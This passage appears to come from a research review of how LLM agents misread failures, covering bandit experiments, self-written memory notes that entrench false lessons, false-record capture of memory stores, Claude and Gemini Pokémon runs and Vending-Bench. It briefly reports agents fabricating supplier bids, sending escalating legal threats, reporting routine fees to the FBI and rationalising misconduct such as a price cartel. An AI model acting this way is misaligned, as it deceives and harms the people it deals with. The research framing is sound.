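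A habit of repeating the last answer might explain the results better. Each prompt listed all earlier trips and ended with the word "Planet", and the model had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. After a long list of trips to Planet X, "X" is a likely continuation regardless of what the trips earned. Gumaan found similar copying with failed tool calls.

Raising the temperature did help in another experiment. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B in 20 runs of 500 rounds at each of several temperatures and counted suffix failures from round 250. The failure rate was 90% at temperatures 0 and 0.7, 85% at 1, and zero at 1.5. Average regret fell from 90 at temperature 0 to about 35 at 1.5, compared with 49 for plain greedy choice and 26 for Thompson sampling.

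At temperature 0, the model chose the best option 10% of the time across all runs, and 10% of runs had no suffix failure. The simplest explanation is that the model chose one option at the start of each run and kept it for all 500 rounds. If so, it usually never tried the best option, so it couldn't have abandoned it after bad luck. Randomness can break this habit, but it doesn't direct the extra tries towards the options the agent knows least about.

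### Paying for a failing plan

An agent starts a bandit game with nothing invested. People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this in 6,500 trials adapted from a classic experiment with people.

In the first study, the model played an executive at a company with two divisions. One division received $10 million, chosen by the model in half of the trials and by a predecessor in the other half. The model then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first $10 million.

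| Results of the first investment | Model had chosen the division | Predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding after poor results, and cut slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. People in the original experiment did the opposite. Responsibility may not explain the larger cuts, though, because in the trials where the model made the first choice, it was also told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement.

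In the second study, the model advised another executive. In 500 trials, it never supported putting more money into a division with poor results. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 63 of another 500, so it may have been reluctant to approve either plan. After good results, it supported leaving the successful division in 429 of 500 trials and staying with it in only 28 of 500, which is hard to reconcile with a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

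The model gave the failing division much more funding in two other situations. In one, two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials when they decided as equals, and in 115 of 249 when one decided and the other advised. These results need checking because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that the consumer division's average share was 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.49.

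In the other situation, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in over 97% of the 2,000 trials. But the character also held stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The options alone gave the character a selfish reason to fund the division. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without these pressures, and the model may have just been playing the character.

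An older test, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), also found little escalation in a model acting alone. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for this bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

In the first study, o4-mini had clear figures showing which division was failing. The ResearchGym agents that kept waiting for better results first had to work out that their experiments were broken, so their persistence can be explained without any attachment to past investment.

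### When early commitment is sensible

Exploration loses some successes in every run, while committing early loses them only when the agent picks the wrong option. Suppose that proper exploration loses 4 successes over a run, and that in 30% of runs a greedy agent settles on an option with a success rate 0.1 below the best. The greedy agent loses an average of 0.03 successes per round, so it does better in runs shorter than about 133 rounds.

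*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) analyses this trade-off for options that either succeed or fail. Below a certain number of rounds, plain greedy choice minimises the paper's upper bound on regret. It does badly in longer runs, and with two options and 1,200 rounds its average regret was 42.5, compared with 6.0 for Thompson sampling.

The best practical policy in their tests, with a regret of 4.1, was a modified greedy rule. It picks the option with the highest value of

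(successes + α) / (tries + β),

where α and β add imaginary successes and tries. With α = β = 2, an option that fails on its first try scores 0.67 instead of 0, and after three straight failures it still scores 0.4. The agent therefore needs more evidence before it drops an option. The paper defends choosing whatever looks best, but not giving up after one or two failures.

Greedy choice can also work well when there are many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with success-or-failure payoffs, its regret over *T* rounds with *k* options is at most on the order of *k* or *T*/*k*, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, the larger value is 5,000 with two options and 100 with a hundred. The result assumes that good options are reasonably common, so when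 there are many options, several are probably almost as good as the best, and the agent is likely to settle on one of them. In such a task, an agent could have a suffix failure in nearly every run and still lose very little.

The best guarantee requires at least √*T* options, which means eight for 50 rounds and eighteen for 300. The experiments with two and five options don't meet this condition, so only the argument about short runs can excuse early commitment there. How well it does so depends on what the commitment cost:

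| Experiment | Rounds | Cost of committing early | Does the defence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, trained models | 50 | None on average, since plain greedy choice earned as much as UCB | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, trained models | 300 | Small on average, but large in the failed games | Partly |
| Choi and colleagues, 60% against 50% | 50 | At most 5 correct answers | Largely |
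| Choi and colleagues, 10% against 50% | 50 | Up to 20 correct answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues, equal planets | 100 | None | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, unequal planets, low temperature | 100 | About 1 or 2 of 75 rewards | Yes |
| Gurjar and colleagues, temperature 1 or below | 500 | Regret of 87–90, against 49 for plain greedy choice | No |

In the main delegation test, even a careful agent would often choose the wrong peer, because the worse peer would still have the better record in about one run in five after each had answered 25 questions.

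Llama did much worse than a greedy agent would, because it hardly compared the options at all. A greedy agent at least tries every option once and switches when another has a better average. Qwen's even split between a 60% and a 40% peer suggests a similar problem.

### From bandits to tools

Bandit results are a poor guide to whether an agent should retry a failed command. In a bandit problem, any failure may be bad luck. But a tool that rejects a call because an argument is missing will reject the same call every time, so the agent is right to abandon that call after one failure. The error message may also show what to change, whereas a payoff of zero never does. And an agent usually has to think of its own alternatives instead of choosing from a fixed list, as in a bandit problem.

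The results are more relevant to choices that an agent makes repeatedly under uncertainty, such as which search tool to use or which other agent to ask. If the agent makes such a choice only a few times, choosing greedily is defensible. But if it keeps the same preference for hundreds of tasks, settling on the wrong option after the first few does much more harm.

Choi and colleagues also tested agents that consulted one another on question-answering and reasoning tasks. Agents told to balance exploration with using known good peers often did worse than agents that chose peers at random. This suggests the weakness isn't limited to artificial bandits, although the peers' answers changed during these tasks, which makes choosing a peer harder.

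Gurjar and colleagues ran the test closest to tool use, in which agents played text games by typing commands. They point out that temperature varies a command's wording, but exploration requires different actions. Two differently worded commands can do the same thing, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word and have different effects. Their method makes the model list several actions, removes those it has already tried in the same situation, and picks from the rest partly at random. In a set of cooking games, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 31% to 46%. Because the method also blocks repeated actions, some of the gain may come from breaking loops rather than from better exploration.

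## How do an agent's own notes preserve a wrong lesson?

In the bandit experiments, the prompt contained the agent's earlier results, so the agent could always reassess which option looked best. An agent that works over many sessions usually reads its own notes instead. Those notes contain its conclusions but often very little of the results behind them.

### From a guess to a recorded fact

Many agents learn through a cycle like this:

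1. The agent attempts a task, with a full record of its actions and their results in its context.
2. It writes a lesson about what happened.
3. The session ends. The full record disappears, or goes into a file that the agent seldom opens.
4. Before the next attempt, the agent reads the lesson.
5. It acts on the lesson and later writes another one about the new result.

In step 2, a guess becomes a recorded fact if the agent writes "this doesn't work" when it knows only that something failed once. The evidence goes missing in step 3. After that, the agent can check the lesson only against new results, and the lesson influences which results it gets. If the lesson advises against an action, the agent may never learn that the action works, which is a case of lock-in.

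*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) describes an example. Thirteen agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island with no assigned task. Each island had raised platforms called mesas, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but the agent kept its files, including one for general knowledge and a log of events.

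Agent 12 concluded that jumping raised its body by only about 0.02 metres. In its notes, it labelled this "verified" and called jumping "useless for climbing real obstacles". It later added, "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas." It never got onto a mesa in 30 hours, while other agents repeatedly climbed them by jumping. Agent 9's notes mention a jump of nearly 7 metres, so Agent 12's figure was too low by a factor of about 300. Perhaps Agent 12 read its position too soon after giving the command, but its note isn't detailed enough to tell.

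The format of the memory made such a mistake hard to undo. Each new session began with the whole knowledge file in the prompt, but only a one-line summary of each event in the log. The instructions for the knowledge file told agents to distinguish what they had verified from what they suspected and to correct disproven beliefs immediately, but also to leave out dates and the history of a belief. An agent in a later session therefore saw the word "verified" without the measurement behind it.

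Agent 9 had wrongly recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again at a greater height and succeeded, whereas Agent 12 had advised itself against trying.

### When bad luck becomes a rule

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how an agent writes lessons in situations where it had almost nothing to learn. Each of the study's 256 invented worlds had a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools for doing it. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In the main test, a scripted agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the last result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run.

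One more failure should hardly matter. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Another failure lowers the better tool's success rate to 83.8%, still far above the other's.

Across eleven current models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when its note was the lesson from the failure, and in 0.4% when its note was about something irrelevant. The log and the last result were the same under both notes, so the lesson made the difference. The effect also required the reported failure, since the rate was only 0.2% when the same lesson appeared beside a report that the better tool had just succeeded.

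Some of this may have been reasonable caution. The effect was about 18 percentage points in the half of the worlds where a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, and about 4 points in the other half, where failures were independent, one-off events according to the log. The lesson still contained no evidence beyond the log and the reported result, but the only information the fresh session had about the note's origin was that it came from earlier runs.

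Results also varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki also looked at three lessons that misled their readers. Each recommended switching to the other tool after an error, and the reader applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

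A lucky success had no comparable effect. When the worse tool happened to work, the fresh session chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons may explain why successes and failures had different effects. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model is told to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and to suggest how to prevent the failure, which implies that the agent did something wrong.

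Asking agents to judge the decision by what they knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving them the same instruction for both outcomes, and letting them write that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every affected model, and Mistral Large 4 did about as badly with either one as without. None of the tests included a tool that was actually broken, so it is unclear whether the new instructions would make agents overlook a real fault.

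Models that rejected bad advice from others still sometimes followed their own wrong lessons. Nakayashiki planted a note that simply ordered the model to use the worse tool first. Kimi K3 disobeyed it in all 1,024 cases and Grok 4.7 in all but four. But after a chance failure, their own lessons led Kimi K3 to the worse tool in 12.5% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 10.5%. A lesson that gives a reason may be more persuasive than a bare order, though the study didn't test this.

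### Fourteen notes about the wrong task

Nakayashiki's models read one lesson once, but in Reflexion, an influential agent design from 2023, the model writes a critique, called a reflection, of each failed attempt and reads its earlier reflections before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analysed old logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld.

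The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of these environments. Dixit and colleagues call 16 of the 50 frozen because at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. According to the paper, none of the 121 reflections in the frozen environments named the object that the task was about.

In one frozen environment, the task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. The paper describes this sequence:

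- The agent made its first attempt without notes and failed. It then wrote a reflection about a tomato and a microwave.
- The environment reset and stated the mug task again. The agent now had both the correct task and its own note in its context. It failed, and wrote about the tomato and the microwave again.
- This continued until the agent had written 14 reflections, all about the tomato and the microwave.

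In another environment, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. For its first three attempts, it followed a search route for a different room layout. It also tried to use an object without walking to it, because its notes gave the wrong location.

The figure of 0 out of 121 needs checking. Dixit and colleagues inferred the correct object from the name of each game file. If they matched the logs to the wrong files, nearly every reflection would seem to be about the wrong object. The same count for the 34 environments that were not frozen would help rule this out, but they don't report it.

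The paper's trial counts add to the doubt. The trial numbers listed for the 16 environments add up to 121. If trials are numbered from zero, we would expect that total from an agent that wrote one reflection after each failure and then succeeded. By these counts, the agent solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten trials, although the paper also states that it solved none within ten. It is hard to see how an agent could solve so many tasks if every note it read was about the wrong object.

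To test whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the agent's notes before each attempt. Two environments that had originally taken 7 and 8 trials now took one. They treat this as causal evidence, but they reran each environment only once. If the agent succeeded on its first attempt, the missing notes can't be the reason, since the original agent had no notes on its first attempt either. (They number some trials from zero, so "one" may mean the second attempt.) In ten other environments, the agent without notes failed for ten trials, although the original counts were all below ten. This would suggest that the false notes had helped, but more likely the reruns differed from the old logs in some other way, which would also weaken the two cases that seem to show harm.

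The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only 2 of the 16 tasks, so remembering the task was not enough to solve it.

An agent can also repeat the same reflection when the feedback is more specific. In one programming problem, the agent received test results after each attempt but wrote nine times that its search did not update its lower and upper bounds, in essentially the same words. It never worked out which input sent the program into an endless loop.

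### How false records take over a store

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of what happens when an agent keeps reading and adding to its notes for a long time. At each step, a model reads a random sample of records from a store, answers a question and adds its answer as a new record. Nobody deletes any records. The researchers put some false records in the store at the start, but no attacker added any later.

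Suppose the store begins with nine false records and one true one, and the model adds 150 more. The share of false records will be 159/160, or about 0.994, if all the new records are false, and 9/160, or about 0.06, if they are all true. Chen and colleagues report the same upper limit, 0.9938, for their own store.

Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, 173 ended in the upper group, 39 in the lower group and 8 in between. A store is "captured" when false records take it over, and "self-cleaning" when the model's own true answers dilute the false ones. The store was captured in seven of the first 15 runs, and four of those seven finished within two records of the upper limit.

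The outcome depends mainly on how readily the model copies a false record. Suppose that it reads *k* records at a time and that a small share *f* of the store is false. Its sample then contains a false record with probability of about *kf*. If the model copies that record with probability γ (gamma), its new record is false with probability of about *kf*γ. The false share therefore grows if

*kf*γ > *f*, which means γ > 1/*k*.

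If a model samples five records at a time and copies a single false record more than 20% of the time, it will gradually fill the store with falsehoods. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, 1/*k* for a sample of *k* records, and it predicted the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs with real facts from Wikidata. Models also copy false records more often when more of the sample is false, which speeds up their spread and explains why so few runs ended with an intermediate share of them.

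Even with frontier models, 85% of runs ended in capture, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half.

Admitting new records only if they passed a consistency check was meant as a safeguard, but it raised the false share to 0.993 for every model, because the check favoured records that agreed with the majority, and most records were false. Labelling records by source helped only if the labels were related to whether the records were true. Adding verified true records helped, but their timing mattered more than their number, because the first few steps largely determine whether a store ends up mostly true or mostly false.

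These rates shouldn't be applied to working agents. Most of the facts were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge to check the stored records against. When the facts were real and every sampled record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41% for the most familiar. Ranking records by similarity instead of sampling them at random also changed the capture rate by 50 percentage points. Finally, the records were answers to factual questions, whereas a lesson about a failed action also changes what the agent does next.

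### Why deleting a lesson may not remove it

Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the mistake from an agent's notes if the agent has already acted on that lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes between reusing an error and reproducing it. An agent reuses an error when it retrieves a faulty lesson and follows it. It reproduces the error when it also records what it did and later uses that record to write a new lesson containing the same mistake.

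Suppose an agent on the island has noted that it should build towers by throwing blocks. It does so for several hours and logs the results. Somebody then deletes the note. When the agent next summarises its log, it finds many towers built by throwing blocks and none built by placing them, so it may again conclude that throwing is how to build towers. Every entry in the log is accurate, but the log only covers throwing because the agent was following the note.

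Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and school-level science experiments. Some agents kept records of earlier attempts, some kept lessons drawn from them, and some kept both. Their own design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records, writes guidance for a single task when that seems useful, and then discards it. The table, based on the paper's results, shows the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over the three benchmarks.

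| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct, a standard agent design) | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Records | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Records and lessons | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Records and temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Despite the paper's title, agents with any of these memories did better on average than agents with none. The title fits one comparison, in which adding lessons to the records lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst case was Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, where the score fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% it scored without memory. Gemma scored higher with the added lessons on two of the three benchmarks.

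Reproduced errors could cause such losses. A simpler possible explanation is that lessons crowd out more useful records, because an agent can retrieve only a limited amount from memory. Wang and colleagues report associations between earlier and later lessons and claim only that these are consistent with reproduction. The success of Anti-Persistence doesn't show which explanation is right, because that design also learns which form of guidance to use for each task. It also can't fully prevent reproduction, since temporary guidance still affects the actions that the agent records.

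If an agent writes each new note from the previous one, an error can persist without affecting its actions. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) studied agents that rewrite a short summary of their progress after every step. In one run, the agent wrote that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot.

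The agent kept repeating this claim through several updates, although it kept observing an empty pot. The claim became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never wrote that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the corrected location became wrong again. Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

### Erasing one false belief

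Agents with worse notes often perform worse, but that alone doesn't show that the notes are the cause. In the Reflexion logs, environments with more repetitive reflections took more trials to solve (correlation 0.81). The repetition may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may have left the agent with nothing new to write. Part of the correlation also comes from how repetition is measured, since each new reflection in a longer run has more earlier ones it could resemble.

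A researcher can separate these explanations by changing one belief in the notes, keeping the model, world and goal the same, and seeing whether performance changes. This is an intervention, like the one in the earlier sprinkler example. The researcher sets the belief from outside, so the difficulty of the task can't have influenced it.

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each island agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared it with agents whose notes were empty. Experience generally helped. When the goal was to get objects onto the Spire, the highest point on the island, experienced agents got 10.3 there on average, while new agents got 3.5. But when the goal was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any of the new agents.

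Agent 7 was among the weakest builders. Its notes contained the false claim that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably, so the agent should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief, then gave the edited agent and an unedited copy five runs at each goal. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Because the unedited copy also had five new runs, bad luck in Agent 7's original attempt can't explain the improvement.

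Erasing a true belief had the opposite effect. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra blocks. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. Without the notes on this technique, Agent 2's average fell from six such towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals didn't change. The effect of a deletion therefore probably depends on which notes are removed.

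A true belief can also do harm. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks while jumping, which sends them much higher. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it got more objects onto it overall. The researchers suggest that it went back to carrying and placing objects, which is slower but more reliable.

The evidence comes from only three agents, which the researchers selected. Three agents and four goals make twelve comparisons, so about 0.6 significant results would be expected by chance even if editing did nothing. Still, each deletion affected the goal where the researchers would have expected it to matter. A further test would be to delete the same amount of unrelated text from Agent 7's notes. Another would be to erase Agent 12's claim about jumping and see whether the agent climbs a mesa or measures the jump badly again.

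### False goals in Gemini's Pokémon run

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes an older and less controlled example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The model's context included a list of goals and summaries of its progress. When false information about the game got into several parts of this context, the model would pursue irrelevant or impossible goals, and the false information could take a very long time to undo. The report calls this context poisoning.

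One such goal concerned a thirsty guard who blocks the player's way. In *Pokémon Blue*, the player gets past him by giving him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original game. Gemini apparently confused the two versions and spent many hours trying to find the TEA. The mistake probably came from its training, so the model might have written the goal down again even if it had been deleted.

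The report also links context poisoning to a strange strategy for leaving an area. Gemini deliberately let all its Pokémon faint instead of looking for the exit. When this happens, the game takes half of the player's money and moves the player to a Pokémon Center. The strategy got Gemini out, but if its notes described an open exit as blocked, it would never have discovered the mistake this way.

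## Are more capable agents less prone to this?

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models can finish the same kind of game with less help, but that doesn't show that they misread fewer failures. A more capable model should notice more of its failures, explain them better and recover sooner. But people also give it longer tasks, where one false belief can affect more actions, and it can find better arguments for that belief. Its remaining failures may also be harder to see once it stops making obvious mistakes.

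Both expectations can be right, depending on whether one counts unnoticed failures per action or per task. Suppose an older agent fails in 10% of its actions and misses 20% of those failures, so 2% of its actions are unnoticed failures. A newer agent fails in 5% and misses 10% of those, so its rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the older agent's. But if the older agent's tasks take 20 actions and the newer agent's take 200, the chance of at least one unnoticed failure in a task is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% for the older agent and 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for the newer one.

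The share of failures that an agent misses can also rise while the agent improves. Suppose an older agent has 80 failures with a plain error message and 20 silent ones, and a newer agent has 10 with a message and 15 silent ones. If both agents notice every failure with a message and none of the silent ones, the older agent misses 20% of its failures and the newer one misses 60%, even though the newer one misses fewer in total (15 rather than 20).

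### Claude's Pokémon runs

The longest series of models on one task comes from a public livestream that David Hershey of Anthropic started in early 2025. Claude models, one after another, play *Pokémon Red*. At each step, the model looks at the screen, reasons about it and presses one or more buttons. Its context can't hold the whole game, so it depends on its own notes.

The first model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post from that spring, reports that Claude once took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a fairly simple cave. It walked in loops and searched solid walls for exits. The same run ended after 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept repeating a few wrong moves and complained that the game might be broken. In the next run, Claude lost a battle and the game sent it back to a point before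 Mt. Moon. Claude concluded that it had already finished the cave, and it deleted its notes on the route.

The next four Claude models reached their sticking points sooner but got no further in the story. Opus 4.5, which was playing in December 2025, got further. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours, or about 19,500 steps at the rate of about 250 an hour that the earlier post implies. People who followed both runs said that Opus 4.5 noticed much sooner when events were repeating, and that it wrote usable route notes and reread them.

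Opus 4.5 still spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building, Silph Co., after needing only 29,000 for everything before it. It was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, but the key it needed was one of them. This is a case of lock-in, because the belief made Opus 4.5 leave items alone, which kept it from finding out that one of them mattered. It eventually picked up the key on one of its many trips, for no reason that viewers could identify. It spent another 112,000 steps in a later building, where it kept recording wrong conclusions about which switch opened which barrier.

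Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but then stayed there for months. The puzzles require the player to push boulders onto switches, and viewers disagreed about whether Claude could see the switches. One said that it could, but usually mistook them for items or decoration. He recalled that Claude once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

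Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It saw the switches easily and was less inclined to see whatever it was looking for, whereas Opus 4.5 had mistaken a grey wall for an elevator. It also left places where it was stuck much sooner. This helped in Silph Co., where it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, gave up, and realized its mistake when it came back.

In other places, Opus 4.7 was wrong to leave. When it struggled in a dark tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up caves. It didn't need the move, because the software already marked the tiles it could walk on, and the tunnel was no harder for it than for earlier models. It also travelled back and forth between caves that it could have solved one at a time. Opus 4.5 had persisted too long, whereas Opus 4.7 gave up too early, and a model can do either without knowing why it is stuck.

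Several things changed besides the model:

- For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for storing screenshots.
- He also allowed more button presses per step, so a run with fewer steps may contain just as many presses.
- Other changes had made the task harder. Earlier versions of the software included hints and a second Claude that criticised the first.
- Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig. Earlier models had used digging to escape from caves when they were confused, and lost their progress each time.

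Nobody has run the older models with the newer software. The obstacles also differ, since a model that gets further meets problems that earlier models never reached. Much of the final success came from better vision, which removes some failures without making the model better at handling the rest. The improvement at Mt. Moon is large enough that luck and software changes are unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence that Claude now acts less often on false information in its notes is much weaker, since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck for months.

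### From misread deliveries to record profits

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent ordered stock by email, told a helper agent to load the machine, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

The typical collapse began with a small misreading. A supplier's confirmation gave the expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. The helper therefore reported errors when it tried to load the machine, and the agent looked for a serious problem when it only had to wait.

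Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models, finishing with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it misread its deliveries, decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, which was evidence that the business was still open, but Claude reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. An agent that is certain the business has closed can't accept the ordinary explanation for the fee, so it has to find another. The overconfident agent in the economic theory blames its teammate in much the same way.

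Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, checked its storage once, before the delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. More capable models generally failed less often, but when they did collapse, the collapse was no milder.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead early on and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to load the machine. It tried again and made some sales. To recover, the model needed a reason to reread the email but no new information.

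A full memory doesn't explain the collapses well. Across models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day the agent's context filled up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context filled up.

#### What the newer scores measure

The current version is a better test of attribution. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, deliveries can now be late or fail altogether, some suppliers are adversarial, and customers demand refunds. An agent whose goods are missing can no longer assume that they will arrive if it waits. The score is the balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

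TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. It describes the year as "competitive", so the figure may come from a variant in which agents compete rather than from the main test. Either way, it is less than a fifth of the about $63,000 that Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, thinks a strong human strategy could earn. The figure can't be compared with the $2,218 from 2025 because the test's length, rules and scoring have all changed.

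Even a reliable comparison of balances wouldn't show whether newer models misread fewer failures. The balance also depends on pricing, bargaining and honesty, and Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while earning its record balance. A model could earn more by cheating more effectively, without checking its deliveries any more carefully.

Not every release has improved the score either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 a step back in performance, though a step forward in alignment. One of the model's weaknesses was dealing with adversarial agents, which has little to do with misreading a delivery date. More computation didn't always help. Anthropic states in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not "max".

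Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) fits the more pessimistic expectation. It argues that models find ways to justify bad behaviour to themselves. Its subject is misconduct rather than failed actions, but a model that can write a plausible defence of a price cartel can presumably write one for a plan that isn't working.

### People and models in unfamiliar games

People get stuck too. One reader of the 2025 Pokémon post recalled that, at eight or nine, he couldn't find the way out of the game's first room. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models more systematically, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Sixty-four people played while thinking aloud. The model data came from published records of Claude and GPT models that worked with one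 of three elaborate scaffolds, which help a model with memory and planning.

The table shows how often each group went wrong and recovered.

| | People (144 games) | Models (119 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15 | 593 |
| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Failed attempts followed by recovery | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |
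| Admissions of not understanding a rule | 79 | 29 |

The two groups have similar recovery rates, and both averaged about seven failed attempts per game. But the first percentage for people comes from only 15 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

The models recorded about five wrong conclusions per game, while people recorded one in every ten games. Liu and colleagues point out that some of this gap comes from the records, because models state their beliefs in notes and code, where a researcher can check them, while people leave many beliefs unspoken. But people also said more often that they didn't understand something. When the goal of a level was unclear, the models had at least one candidate goal in 79 of 83 cases, and people had one in 36 of 57. Of the actions people took to learn something, 41% were exploration with no particular hypothesis, compared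 with 11% for the models. The models seem quicker to adopt an explanation, so they have more explanations to test and more that could be wrong.

#### Why the recovery rates look so good

Every game in the table ended in success, and this affects the correction rates. Suppose two models each play 100 games, and in each game form one false belief that makes winning impossible until the model corrects it. The first model corrects the belief in 90 games and the second in 10. If a researcher keeps only the games that were won, both models have a correction rate of 100%. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied had the opposite problem, because runs in which the agent recovered seldom got into the sample.

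The 142 wrong conclusions that the models never corrected must therefore not have stopped them from winning. Successful games contained more than one of these on average. They might do harm if an agent carried them into another task, but the study didn't test that.

The table also leaves out 100 games that models played without the elaborate scaffolds, and they won far fewer of those. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games in the standard setup and all 25 with an adapter that preserves more of its reasoning between steps. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports a similar gap in the official scores.

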